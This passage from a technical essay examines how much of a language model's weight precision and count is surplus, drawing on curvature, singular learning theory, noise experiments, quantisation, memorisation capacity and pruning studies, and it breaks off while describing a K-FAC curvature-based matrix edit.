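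Some curvatures in real networks are negative, meaning the loss curves downwards in those directions. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights on Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on that text. The estimate used only 10 Lanczos steps, and the paper calls it indicative. But if negative curvatures are common, they can cancel positive ones in the trace, so noise could leave the average loss unchanged even in a network with many steep directions.

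### Where valleys cross

Counting flat directions can fail even when there are no negative curvatures and the Hessian is known exactly. Suppose a network with two weights in a row outputs w₁w₂x, its inputs are 1 and −1, and the correct output is always zero. Its mean squared error is w₁²w₂². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the weight settings with zero error form two lines that cross at the origin.

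At the origin, every entry of the Hessian is zero, so both directions count as flat and both weights look irrelevant. Either weight can move alone without any effect, but moving both to 1 raises the error to 1. The setting w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0 computes the same function as the origin, but its curvature is zero along w₁ and 0.5 along w₂, so only one direction is flat.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, avoids this problem by measuring volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. For small ε, the volume follows the law

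V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The coefficient measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The table shows this for three losses, with each volume given as a percentage of the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Tolerance ε | Bowl: w₁² + w₂² | Single valley: w₁² | Crossed valleys: w₁²w₂² |
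|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.1% | 0.79% |
| Coefficient λ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the bowl, the good settings form a circle of area πε, so making the tolerance 100 times tighter makes the area 100 times smaller. In the single valley, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the same change makes the area only 10 times smaller. In the crossed valleys, the area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The square root gives the same coefficient as in the single valley. The logarithm comes from the extra room around the crossing and makes the multiplicity 2. Doubling the coefficient gives an effective count of one weight out of two for the crossed valleys, whereas the Hessian at the origin gave a count of zero.

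Each direction with positive curvature adds ½ to the coefficient, so the coefficient is at least half the number of such directions. Directions with zero curvature can also add to it. For example, a loss of w⁴ has no curvature at w = 0, but its coefficient is ¼. With d weights, the coefficient is at most d/2, which it reaches when the loss has positive curvature in every direction.

λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, where even a very slight curvature counts in full. A direction with a curvature of 0.0134 adds as much to λ as one with a curvature of 828.6, although at a tolerance of 0.01 the weights can move about 250 times further along the first. A network's exact coefficient could therefore be close to d/2 even if the network is easy to compress at practical tolerances.

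### From volume to code length

Urdshals and colleagues connect the coefficient to compression through a two-part code. A sender wants to transmit n pieces of data to someone who has the same network design but not the trained weights. The sender first transmits a description of a trained model, and then the data, compressed using that model's predictions. They prove that such a code can come within

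λ log n − (m−1) log log n

nats of the shortest average length possible for someone who knows the true probabilities, apart from a term that stays bounded as n grows.

The proof groups the possible models so that predictions within a group differ by a KL divergence of at most ε. A group that occupies a large volume of weight settings gets a short code, because its weights need little precision. Naming a group takes log(total volume / V(ε)) nats, which is about λ log(1/ε) by the volume law. The best ε is proportional to 1/n. A larger ε lengthens the description of the data by more than it shortens the description of the model, and a smaller one encodes differences too small to matter for n data points. With a million data points, the formula gives 13.8 nats for the bowl, 6.9 for the single valley and 4.3 for the crossed valleys.

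The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities exactly. The independence assumption fits text poorly, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for applications to language. They suggest treating each full context window as one data point.

The rule for the number of bits per weight also relies on a less formal assumption, that rounding is safe if a grid cell has no more volume than the region of good settings. A cell that meets this condition may still be the wrong shape to fit inside the region. For the single valley at ε = 0.0001, the good strip is 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square with the same area has sides of 0.2, ten times the strip's width. An efficient code would store w₁ precisely and w₂ very coarsely, whereas ordinary rounding gives every weight the same number of levels.

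### Testing the coefficient on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues then compared estimates of the coefficient with several kinds of compression, using their tolerance of 0.5 nats. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000.

| Test | What they did | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | rounded all weights to evenly spaced values | the number of values needed rose in a straight line over selected checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98) |
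| Factorisation | truncated singular values in some of the layers | the share of parameters needed mostly rose, but levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
| Relative noise | added noise proportional to each weight | the tolerable noise mostly fell |
| Absolute noise | added equally strong noise to every weight | no simple relation |
| Pruning | removed random attention heads, then retrained for 1,000 steps | results too irregular to compare |

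They suggest that the results for absolute noise were disturbed because the weights grew during training. This fits the earlier example, in which rescaling two weights changed their noise tolerance without changing the function.

The close fit for quantisation is encouraging but hard to interpret. The rule predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the plots show a straight line for the number of values itself. These are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. More seriously, the coefficient rises steadily during training in most of the models, and the results look much the same when plotted against training steps instead. Any other quantity that grows during training might fit as well. A better test would compare networks with different coefficients at the same stage of training.

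The estimates also seem too small, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. If λ were 500 for the largest model, its effective count would be 1,000 weights out of 6.9 billion, and about 500 bits would be enough to store the whole model within 0.5 nats. The pruning and truncation results for models of similar size make that very implausible.

The estimation method probably explains part of the gap. It starts a random walk at the trained weights and pulls it both towards lower loss and back to the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss during the walk, multiplied by a constant, nβ. This is a noise test in which the noise spreads further along flatter directions. With the settings for Pythia (nβ = 30 and a return pull of strength 300), a direction with curvature h in a quadratic bowl adds ½·h/(h+10) to the estimate. A curvature of 828.6 adds 0.49, close to the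 full ½, but one of 0.0134 adds only 0.0007. If most directions in Pythia are similarly flat, the estimate leaves out nearly all of them.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates change with nβ and are unrealistic for large models, and that the usual theory of such random walks does not cover all neural networks. The method is accurate for deep linear networks, where theory gives the true coefficient. For language models, they use it only to compare checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, and it can't yet measure what fraction of a language model's weights is noise.

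### Noise that improves a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that small random changes to a language model's weights often alter its performance on particular tasks, sometimes for the better. They made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with σ = 0.001, and counted how many did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the model with half a billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, where the task is to find a calculation that reaches a target number, it rose from 8% to 60%.

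Much of the rise from 0% to 64% could mean that the noise stops doing harm as models grow, since about half the copies would match or beat the original if noise had no real effect and scores varied only by chance. But the share of copies that improved by a clear margin, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size.

The noisy copies that did best on one task tended to do worse on others, and this specialisation increased with model size. Gan and Isola argue that the average pretraining loss can be flat even where performance on individual tasks varies, because gains on some tasks offset declines on others. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, its noisy copies continued a straight line in many different ways, but when they trained it only on straight lines, all the copies continued the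 line almost perfectly.

They also turned the effect into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, tests them on 200 example questions, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote on their answers. This matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most of their comparisons. Some of the gain was superficial. On GSM8K, a model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from correcting the format of answers and 12.3 from solving new problems.

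Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they do not require noise in the weights. They left the model unchanged and added random numbers to its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities for each token. Each set of numbers, or bias, stayed the same for every token the model generated and every question. They then chose the best biases and took a vote, as RandOpt does with noisy copies. The table gives the percentage accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model.

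| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| Noisy weights, selection and vote (5,000 copies) | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Random output biases, selection and vote (1,000 biases) | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |
| Ordinary random sampling and vote | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |

When both methods tried 5,000 candidates, their results did not differ significantly for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The output biases were significantly better in three of the remaining six and worse in the other three. On strong models, sampling several answers and taking a vote gave most of the gain, so much of the gain comes from combining varied answers. Selection mattered more on weaker models, whose ordinary samples were too often wrong.

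Dufour and colleagues also calculated how the noise in the weights would change the logits if its effects were purely linear. This approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top-ranked token at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at σ = 0.004. At the smaller scale, then, the noise acts mostly by shifting the model's output scores. The researchers do not rule out useful specialists near the trained weights. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, whereas the highest shares of successful copies came from larger models.

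Gröger, Wen and Brbić offer another explanation in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026). They find that adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer can adapt a model to a task about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Random noise in the weights might sometimes produce a similar shift by luck. In their search on GSM8K, they made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models and kept the 20 with the highest scores. On average, only a fifth of those 20 still beat the original on new questions, so most had just been lucky on the questions used to select them.

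The reply from Dufour and colleagues weakens the case for hidden experts, but both groups find that noise with σ = 0.001 changes a model's answers, so the noise isn't functionally irrelevant. The groups disagree about whether the improved answers reveal anything special about the nearby weights.

### Small changes during pretraining

A change to the weights can also be too small to matter at first and grow later. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000 they copied the model and made a random change to the copy's weights, equal in size to one part in 100,000 of the weights' overall size. They then trained both versions on the same text in the same order.

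After 200 more steps, the two versions had different most likely next tokens at 35.7% of positions and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. When they generated text by always choosing the most likely token, only 0.8% of the passages were identical. Yet their losses on held-out text remained close. On 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

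When the same experiment started at step 4,000, none of those 200 answers changed. After 1,000 further steps, next-token disagreement was about 27% for changes made at step 2,000 and 1 to 1.5% for changes made at step 4,000. In OLMo-1B, a larger model, the disagreement averaged about 2.3%.

Liu and colleagues developed a score for finding sensitive moments, but the learning rate predicted the final difference between the training updates better, with a correlation of 0.98 against the score's 0.64. Large training steps therefore explain much of the effect. Further training amplified the difference, so the result is not evidence that a finished model needs five digits of precision in its weights.

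The experiment does show that equal loss does not mean equal function. If a model is almost undecided between two tokens, a tiny change in their scores can reverse their order while barely affecting the loss. The effects of larger changes can cancel when the loss is averaged, as in the earlier example of two swapped probabilities. In the runs that started from step 2,000, a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions reached about 0.20 nats after 1,000 steps, although their losses differed by at most 0.06. A tolerance of 0.06 nats would therefore class the networks as equivalent if applied to the loss, but as different if applied to their predictions.

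## Bits per weight and the effect of longer training

Researchers use pruning to measure how many weights a network can lose, and quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer levels, to measure how much precision it can lose. Developers usually store each weight of a language model in 16 bits, but can often round it to 4 bits with little effect on the model's predictions.

### Rounding and outliers

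The simplest method spaces the allowed values evenly. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) sets the spacing from the largest weight in a group. With 4 bits there are 16 allowed values, from −8 to 7 times a fixed step. The step is the size of the largest weight divided by 7. Each weight moves to the nearest allowed value. The table shows the same four weights rounded twice, once on their own and once in a group that also contains a weight of 7.0.

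| Original weight | Rounded on their own (step 0.1) | Rounded together with a weight of 7.0 (step 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| −0.42 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | 0 |

The outlier makes the step ten times larger, and three of the four weights become zero. Practical methods therefore give each small group of weights, often 128 of them, its own step, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its group. GPTQ, a widely used method, also adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors, much as SparseGPT does for deletions. AWQ, another popular method, uses sample inputs to protect the weights that matter most to each layer's output.

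Each extra bit halves the step, which should cut the damage to about a quarter, as halving the size of random noise does. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (2026), which encodes weights jointly instead of one at a time, reports that each extra bit reduces the KL divergence from the original predictions about fourfold in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, as expected. In the 8-billion-weight version, the factor varies from 3 to 8.

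### Losses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Rounding weights to 8 bits does almost no damage. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fits a formula to models rounded to between 2 and 4 bits. Extrapolated to 8 bits, the formula gives a loss increase of about 0.01 nats for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens.

The next table shows the rise in loss, in nats, for two small Qwen3 models at lower precisions without retraining. The rises are calculated from average perplexities over three text collections in *TTQ* (2026).

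| Model and method | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain rounding | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.39 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AWQ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plain rounding | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.91 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AWQ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 4.3 |

With a good quantization method, using 4 bits per weight degrades these models very little, using 3 bits degrades them noticeably, and using 2 bits makes them unusable. Plain rounding to 2 bits gives perplexities in the millions, which is worse than assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.

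Larger models can do without the better method at 4 bits. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) applied plain rounding to Qwen3-32B, using NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, NVFP4. The loss on web text rose by only 0.019 nats, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. But the KL divergence was 0.045 nats, more than twice the rise in loss, and the most likely next token changed at 10.7% of positions.

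Retraining makes much lower precision possible. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) trains models further while lowering the precision of their weights in stages, and splits up the channels that contain outliers. At 2 bits, LLaMA-3.2-3B's loss is higher than the 16-bit model's by 0.34 nats on Wikipedia text and 0.45 nats on C4. As with pruning, a result that depends on retraining is weak evidence about which digits of the original weights were surplus.

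Developers can also use 4-bit weights for most of the calculations throughout training, while keeping a more precise copy to accumulate small updates. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a 12-billion-weight model this way on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss was less than 1% above that of an 8-bit version for most of training, and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), six 4-bit recipes for an 8-billion-weight Llama model finished 0.87 to 2.88% above the 16-bit loss, or 0.02 to 0.07 nats. The best recipe kept the last four blocks of layers at 16 bits. Outliers raise the loss here too, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the gap in a smaller model from 0.94% to 0.59%, mostly by treating the outlier channels separately.

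Kumar and colleagues treat training at low precision as equivalent to having fewer weights. In their formula, a network with N weights trained at P bits performs like a 16-bit network with about N(1 − e^(−P/2.67)) weights. Leaving out a small fitted offset, the formula gives 78% of N at 4 bits and 95% at 8 bits. When they also lowered the precision of the activations and attention, 7 to 8 bits made the best use of computing power. They fitted these numbers using small models and evenly spaced values, and they warn that the constants will differ in other settings.

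### Errors that later layers cancel

A network acquires its tolerance to rounding in training. Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of both the trained Qwen3-32B and a randomly initialised copy to 4 bits. The weight errors were small and almost the same size in both, but the error in the final internal state was 5.5 times larger in the random copy. The small size of the weight errors is therefore not enough to explain why the trained model still works after rounding.

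Chen and colleagues traced it to a kind of self-correction, in which the new error from each layer of the trained model tends to point opposite to the error from earlier layers. Over the first 48 of the model's 64 layers, this cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers added. In the random network it cancelled almost nothing. When they removed the cancellation from layers 17 to 48 of the trained model, the relative error at the end nearly tripled. Almost all of the cancellation came from layers responding to the altered input, and less than 0.1% came directly from the changes to their own weights.

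Surplus precision is harder to interpret because later layers undo part of the change that rounding makes to each layer's computation. The small effect on the output therefore understates how much the removed digits contributed, as it does when an attention head is removed and other heads compensate.

In *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights*, Ivan (2022) trained small image classifiers normally, converted their weights to integers and overwrote the least significant bits. The lowest six bits could take any value without much effect on accuracy. The sign bit mattered most, followed by the next two most significant bits.

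Ivan also trained a ResNet with 32-bit weights in which only those three bits could change. The other 29 held random noise, passages from *Hamlet* or the weights of 29 other networks, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. This does not make those 29 bits irrelevant in the finished network, because together they can shift a weight by up to a quarter of its maximum size, and the three trained bits had adapted to whatever they contained, much as trained layers adapt to frozen random ones.

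### Storage, entropy and capacity

Three different quantities go by the name of "bits per weight". Their values for language models are far apart.

| Quantity | What it measures | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | space that the number format reserves for each weight | 16 bits, or about 4 after rounding |
| Entropy | space needed to store exactly the same values with the best code for their frequencies | about 10.6 bits |
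| Capacity | random data that a network can memorise, divided by its number of weights | about 3.6 bits |

Entropy is the average of −log₂ p over the stored values, where p is the fraction of the time each value occurs. A file with low entropy compresses well without loss because common values can have short codes and rare values long ones. Most language models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size) and seven for the fraction (the digits that set its precise value). *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign and fraction are almost incompressible, while the exponent needs only about 2.6 of its 8 bits. *ZipServ* (2026) finds the same in models from three developers and puts the limit of lossless compression at about 10.6 bits per weight.

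Lossless compression therefore removes about a third of the stored bits without changing the network's output on any data. But it removes no weights, and the saving has almost nothing to do with what the network has learned. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers from a bell curve have an entropy of 10.46 bits in the same format, nearly the same as trained weights. If their standard deviation is 1, about 76% of such numbers are between 0.25 and 2 in size, so they use only three of the format's 256 exponents. According to *Huff-LLM* (2025), lossless methods save more space in BF16 than in another 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits, so the format itself accounts for much of the surplus bits.

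Measuring capacity requires training new networks. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained theirs on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a trained network's probabilities let us encode a sequence in 100 bits, the network has memorised the other 604.

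They trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of these sequences until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 for models with 16-bit weights and only 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights, so nearly all of the extra bits went unused for memorisation. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more.

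The result depends on the kind of data. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, using what *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes as synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers to memorise random labels and found 0.78 bits per weight. The measurement can also give zero for a network that has learned something. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on random sequences of 704 bits. An adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on the largest dataset reduced the code length of new random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. Its measured memorisation was still zero, because none of its training sequences had a code length below 704 bits.

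The capacity of 3.6 bits per weight is the most that a network stored when its training data consisted entirely of things to memorise. A language model trained on text also learns general patterns, which the measurement deliberately excludes, and it may never use all of that capacity. The figure is also an average, so it does not mean that every weight holds 3.6 bits. A network in which half of the weights held 7.2 bits each and the rest held nothing would have the same capacity.

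When a network is full, its capacity limits how far its weights can be rounded without losing data. If it holds 3.6 bits of random data per weight, rounding to 3 bits per weight must destroy at least a sixth of that data, and rounding to 2 bits at least 44%. Applying this limit to an ordinary language model requires knowing how full the model is.

### Does longer training use up the spare precision?

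If training keeps adding information to a fixed number of weights, longer training should leave less precision to spare. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern in models with 30 to 220 million weights, which they trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded. The rise in loss was roughly proportional to

D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits after rounding. Doubling the training data increases the damage by about 42%, and removing one bit multiplies it by about 5.4. At high enough ratios of tokens to weights, more training made the rounded model worse, because the additional damage outweighed the improvement in the original.

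*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* derived a similar formula from over 1,500 rounded checkpoints of Pythia models, with damage growing as D^0.53. The formula predicts that rounding a 7-billion-weight model will raise its loss by 0.2 nats at 3 bits after 0.3 trillion training tokens, and at 4 bits after 4.5 trillion. The paper suggests that a model unharmed by rounding has not yet used its full precision and could benefit from more training.

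Tests with random noise support the same conclusion. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added noise of a fixed size to models at different stages of pretraining, and the resulting rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens. Beyond a certain point, further training made the noisy version worse even as the original kept improving.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of data is the main cause. They rounded hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, covering models with up to 32 billion weights trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest case is the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3. Its developers held the learning rate constant for most of training and then reduced it quickly. After an early rise, the damage from rounding to 4 bits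 stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own 160-million-weight model and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, from about 12 to 100 billion tokens. The damage was about the same after each decay. They argue that the earlier studies confused the effect of data with that of the learning rate. For example, the Pythia checkpoints come from partway through a schedule in which the learning rate falls as the number of tokens rises.

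A plausible mechanism for their account is that large training steps keep moving the weights around, so the fine digits cannot hold much useful information, while smaller steps let the network settle into a narrower valley of the loss, where those digits matter. In the 160-million-weight model, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of the loss's curvature, stayed stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly as the learning rate decayed, closely following the damage from rounding. The gap between the 4-bit training run with 10 trillion tokens and its 8-bit version also widened when the learning rate fell, which fits this explanation.

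The learning rate does not fully explain the damage. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used their preferred schedule on a 70-million-weight model, the damage still grew with the amount of data, though more slowly than under the older schedule. Kumar and colleagues had also found that the trend persisted when they tried a different schedule on their smallest model. The amount of data may matter more when a very small model trains for a long time.

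The evidence supports the claim that longer training leaves less slack in small models and within some training recipes, but not as a general law about the number of tokens. The formulas extrapolate badly to recent models. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* predicts that quantizing a model with a billion weights to 4 bits after 5.8 trillion tokens of training would raise its loss by 0.5 nats. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, yet its loss rises by only 0.19 nats with plain rounding and 0.06 with AWQ. Quantizing the weights in smaller groups may explain part of the difference. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports on a model trained mostly at 4 bits. Switching to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens lowered the loss by 0.33% after 5 trillion tokens and by 0.34% after 10 trillion, so the extra precision helped about as much after twice the training.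 A switch at 16 trillion tokens lowered the loss by only 0.03%, but training was unstable at that point.

Developers can also change how much precision a model needs without changing the amount of data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced the damage from rounding, even when the models compared had similar loss, and that averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced it too. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), rounding Pythia-70M to 4 bits raised its perplexity by 10.2% to 14.6%, depending on the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained 60-million-weight models on up to 192 billion tokens and also found that 4-bit rounding did much more harm after long training. A training method that favours flat regions of the loss cut that harm by a factor of two to three with the same number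 of tokens.

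## Weights needed only for rare facts and difficult tasks

Most of the figures so far are averages over a lot of text, which can hide weights that matter a great deal on very few inputs. Suppose some weights store one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and the model needs it on one token in a million. With those weights, the model gives the right name a probability of 90%, a loss of 0.105 nats. Without them, the probability is 0.01% and the loss is 9.21 nats. The loss on that token rises by 9.1 nats, but the average over all text rises by only 0.0000091 nats. A network could therefore lose about 1,100 such facts and stay within a tolerance of 0.01 nats. At 0.25 nats, roughly the tolerance at which half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights can be removed, it could lose about 27,000.

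Using more test text doesn't solve the problem. A sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing the fact, and a sample of three million has a 95% chance, but the average barely changes even when the fact appears. Finding the damage requires looking at the worst-affected tokens separately or asking the model about the fact.

### Rare cases fail first

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), an early study of image classifiers, found that pruned networks keep almost all their overall accuracy but get worse at classifying less common kinds of image. People also found it harder to classify the images on which pruned and intact networks disagreed most, so the effects of rarity and difficulty are hard to tell apart.

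Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, studied how pruning affects rare classes. One of their two datasets consists of chest X-rays, in which the most common label appears on 44,625 training images and the rarest on 88. They pruned classifiers to as much as 95% sparsity by four methods, including random deletion, and recorded the sparsity at which average precision for each disease had fallen by a fifth. Rarer diseases generally reached that point at lower sparsity, although the strength of the link varied between methods. The pattern also appeared with the two methods that trained the network after choosing which weights to delete.

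Language models show a similar split between recalling facts and other abilities. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) used SparseGPT to prune four models with 13 to 33 billion weights, and recorded how many weights could be deleted before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

| What the model has to do | Weights removable |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
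| Answer other factual questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Answer trivia questions with the evidence in the prompt | 50% |
| Answer search-engine questions with the evidence in the prompt | 60% |
| Learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Use a made-up answer from the prompt that contradicts the real one | 70% |

The removable share more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, even though every row uses the same tolerance and pruning method. Recalling facts seems to require more weights than using information in the prompt. Jin and colleagues saw the same split when they compared separately trained models of different sizes, so it isn't specific to pruning.

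### The Junk DNA hypothesis

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose more generally, in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, that the smallest weights seem unnecessary on easy tasks but hold knowledge that harder tasks require, and that deleting them does irreparable damage. The name refers to parts of the genome that biologists once thought useless and later found to be partly functional.

Yin and colleagues defined "harder" tasks in several ways, one of which was having less data for fine-tuning. They pruned RoBERTa, an early language model, by magnitude and then fine-tuned it on classification tasks. With 70% or more of the usual data, it could lose 30 to 50% of its weights without doing worse than the intact model. With 10 or 25% of the data, it could lose at most 20%.

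The researchers also defined difficulty by comparing common and rare languages. Deleting just 5% of the weights of mBART, a translation model, noticeably harmed its translation between Gujarati and Burmese, which had little training data. Russian and Vietnamese were the easy pair. The researchers also gave trivia questions to Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on LLaMA. It tolerated the loss of 30 to 50% of its weights when it could consult a source text, but did worse after losing only 5 to 10% when it had to answer from memory. The tasks' order of difficulty was the same when weights were removed with SparseGPT or Wanda instead of magnitude pruning.

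To compare unrelated tasks, they measured how far the model fell short of people, as a percentage of the human score. RoBERTa-Large scored 96.2% on judging the sentiment of film reviews, against 97.8% for people, a gap of 1.6%. On commonsense questions, it scored 72.1% against 89.0%, a gap of 19.0%. When they paired similar tasks, pruning generally harmed the task with the larger gap sooner.

These measures of difficulty are uneven. The gaps in one pair of tasks are only 1.6% and 2.3%, and the two tasks use different scoring. A task that people and models both do badly also counts as easy, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiment with less fine-tuning data, the pruned model has fewer examples from which to recover performance, so the result may reflect the difficulty of recovery more than what the small weights stored.

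Their best evidence comes from comparing four ways to fine-tune RoBERTa: leaving all the weights free to change, freezing the small ones, deleting the small ones permanently, and deleting them but letting them grow back. The two versions that kept the pretrained values did better than the two that deleted them. A network whose deleted weights can grow back has as many adjustable weights as before, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it did worse. Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights did no harm on the easier tasks, and freezing up to 70% did none on the harder ones. The network therefore needed the small weights' pretrained values but hardly needed to change them during fine-tuning.

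However, "irreparable" is too strong. Fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with pretraining data, and when LLaMA-2-7B lost the smallest 70% of its weights, retraining on 524 million tokens brought its perplexity most of the way back to the original level. It is much less certain that such retraining also restores rare facts, because a fact that comes up once in a billion tokens has only about a 40% chance of appearing in 524 million.

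Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, argue that compression mostly displaces knowledge instead of erasing it. They rounded LLaMA-7B to 3 bits per weight and tried to recover its performance in two ways. One added a small set of trained weights to the model. The other put a learned prompt, a list of trained numbers that works like extra words, in front of each question without changing the model. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 57.6% to 58.1% with the added weights and to 58.8% with the prompts. On trivia questions, it rose from 33.0% to 34.9% and 36.4%, respectively.

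A prompt trained on general text is unlikely to contain the answers to trivia questions, so the extra correct answers probably came from knowledge still in the rounded weights. But the gains are small. When Hoang and colleagues deleted half of the weights instead of rounding them, the best method recovered only 0.37 percentage points on average. Some knowledge evidently survives compression in a form that is hard for the model to use, but these results don't show that most of the knowledge that seems lost is still there.

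### Rewriting a matrix by curvature

Size is a crude way to identify rarely used weights, since a small weight can have a strong input. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead sorted the contents of weight matrices by curvature. The Hessian of even one matrix is too large to store, so they used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

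Let a be the list of numbers that enters a matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Adding a small amount t of the rank-one matrix uvᵀ to W changes the output by t(v·a) along u. The loss then changes by about t(u·g)(v·a). The average of (u·g)²(v·a)² over many tokens serves as the curvature in that direction. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of two averages:

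curvature along uvᵀ ≈ average of (u·g)² × average of (v·a)²

The two sides are equal if the squared terms are uncorrelated. The approximation needs only the input covariance matrix A (the average of aaᵀ) and the gradient covariance matrix G (the average of ggᵀ). For a 768×3072 weight matrix, together they have about 10 million entries, compared with 5.6 trillion for the full Hessian.

The edit has four steps:

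1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and calculate A and G. The gradients use tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no correct answers.
2. Find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of A, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, and the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of G, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … . Rewrite W as a table of coefficients, Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Rank the coefficients by their curvature, λᵢμⱼ, and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.
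4. Set the other coefficients to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary matrix.

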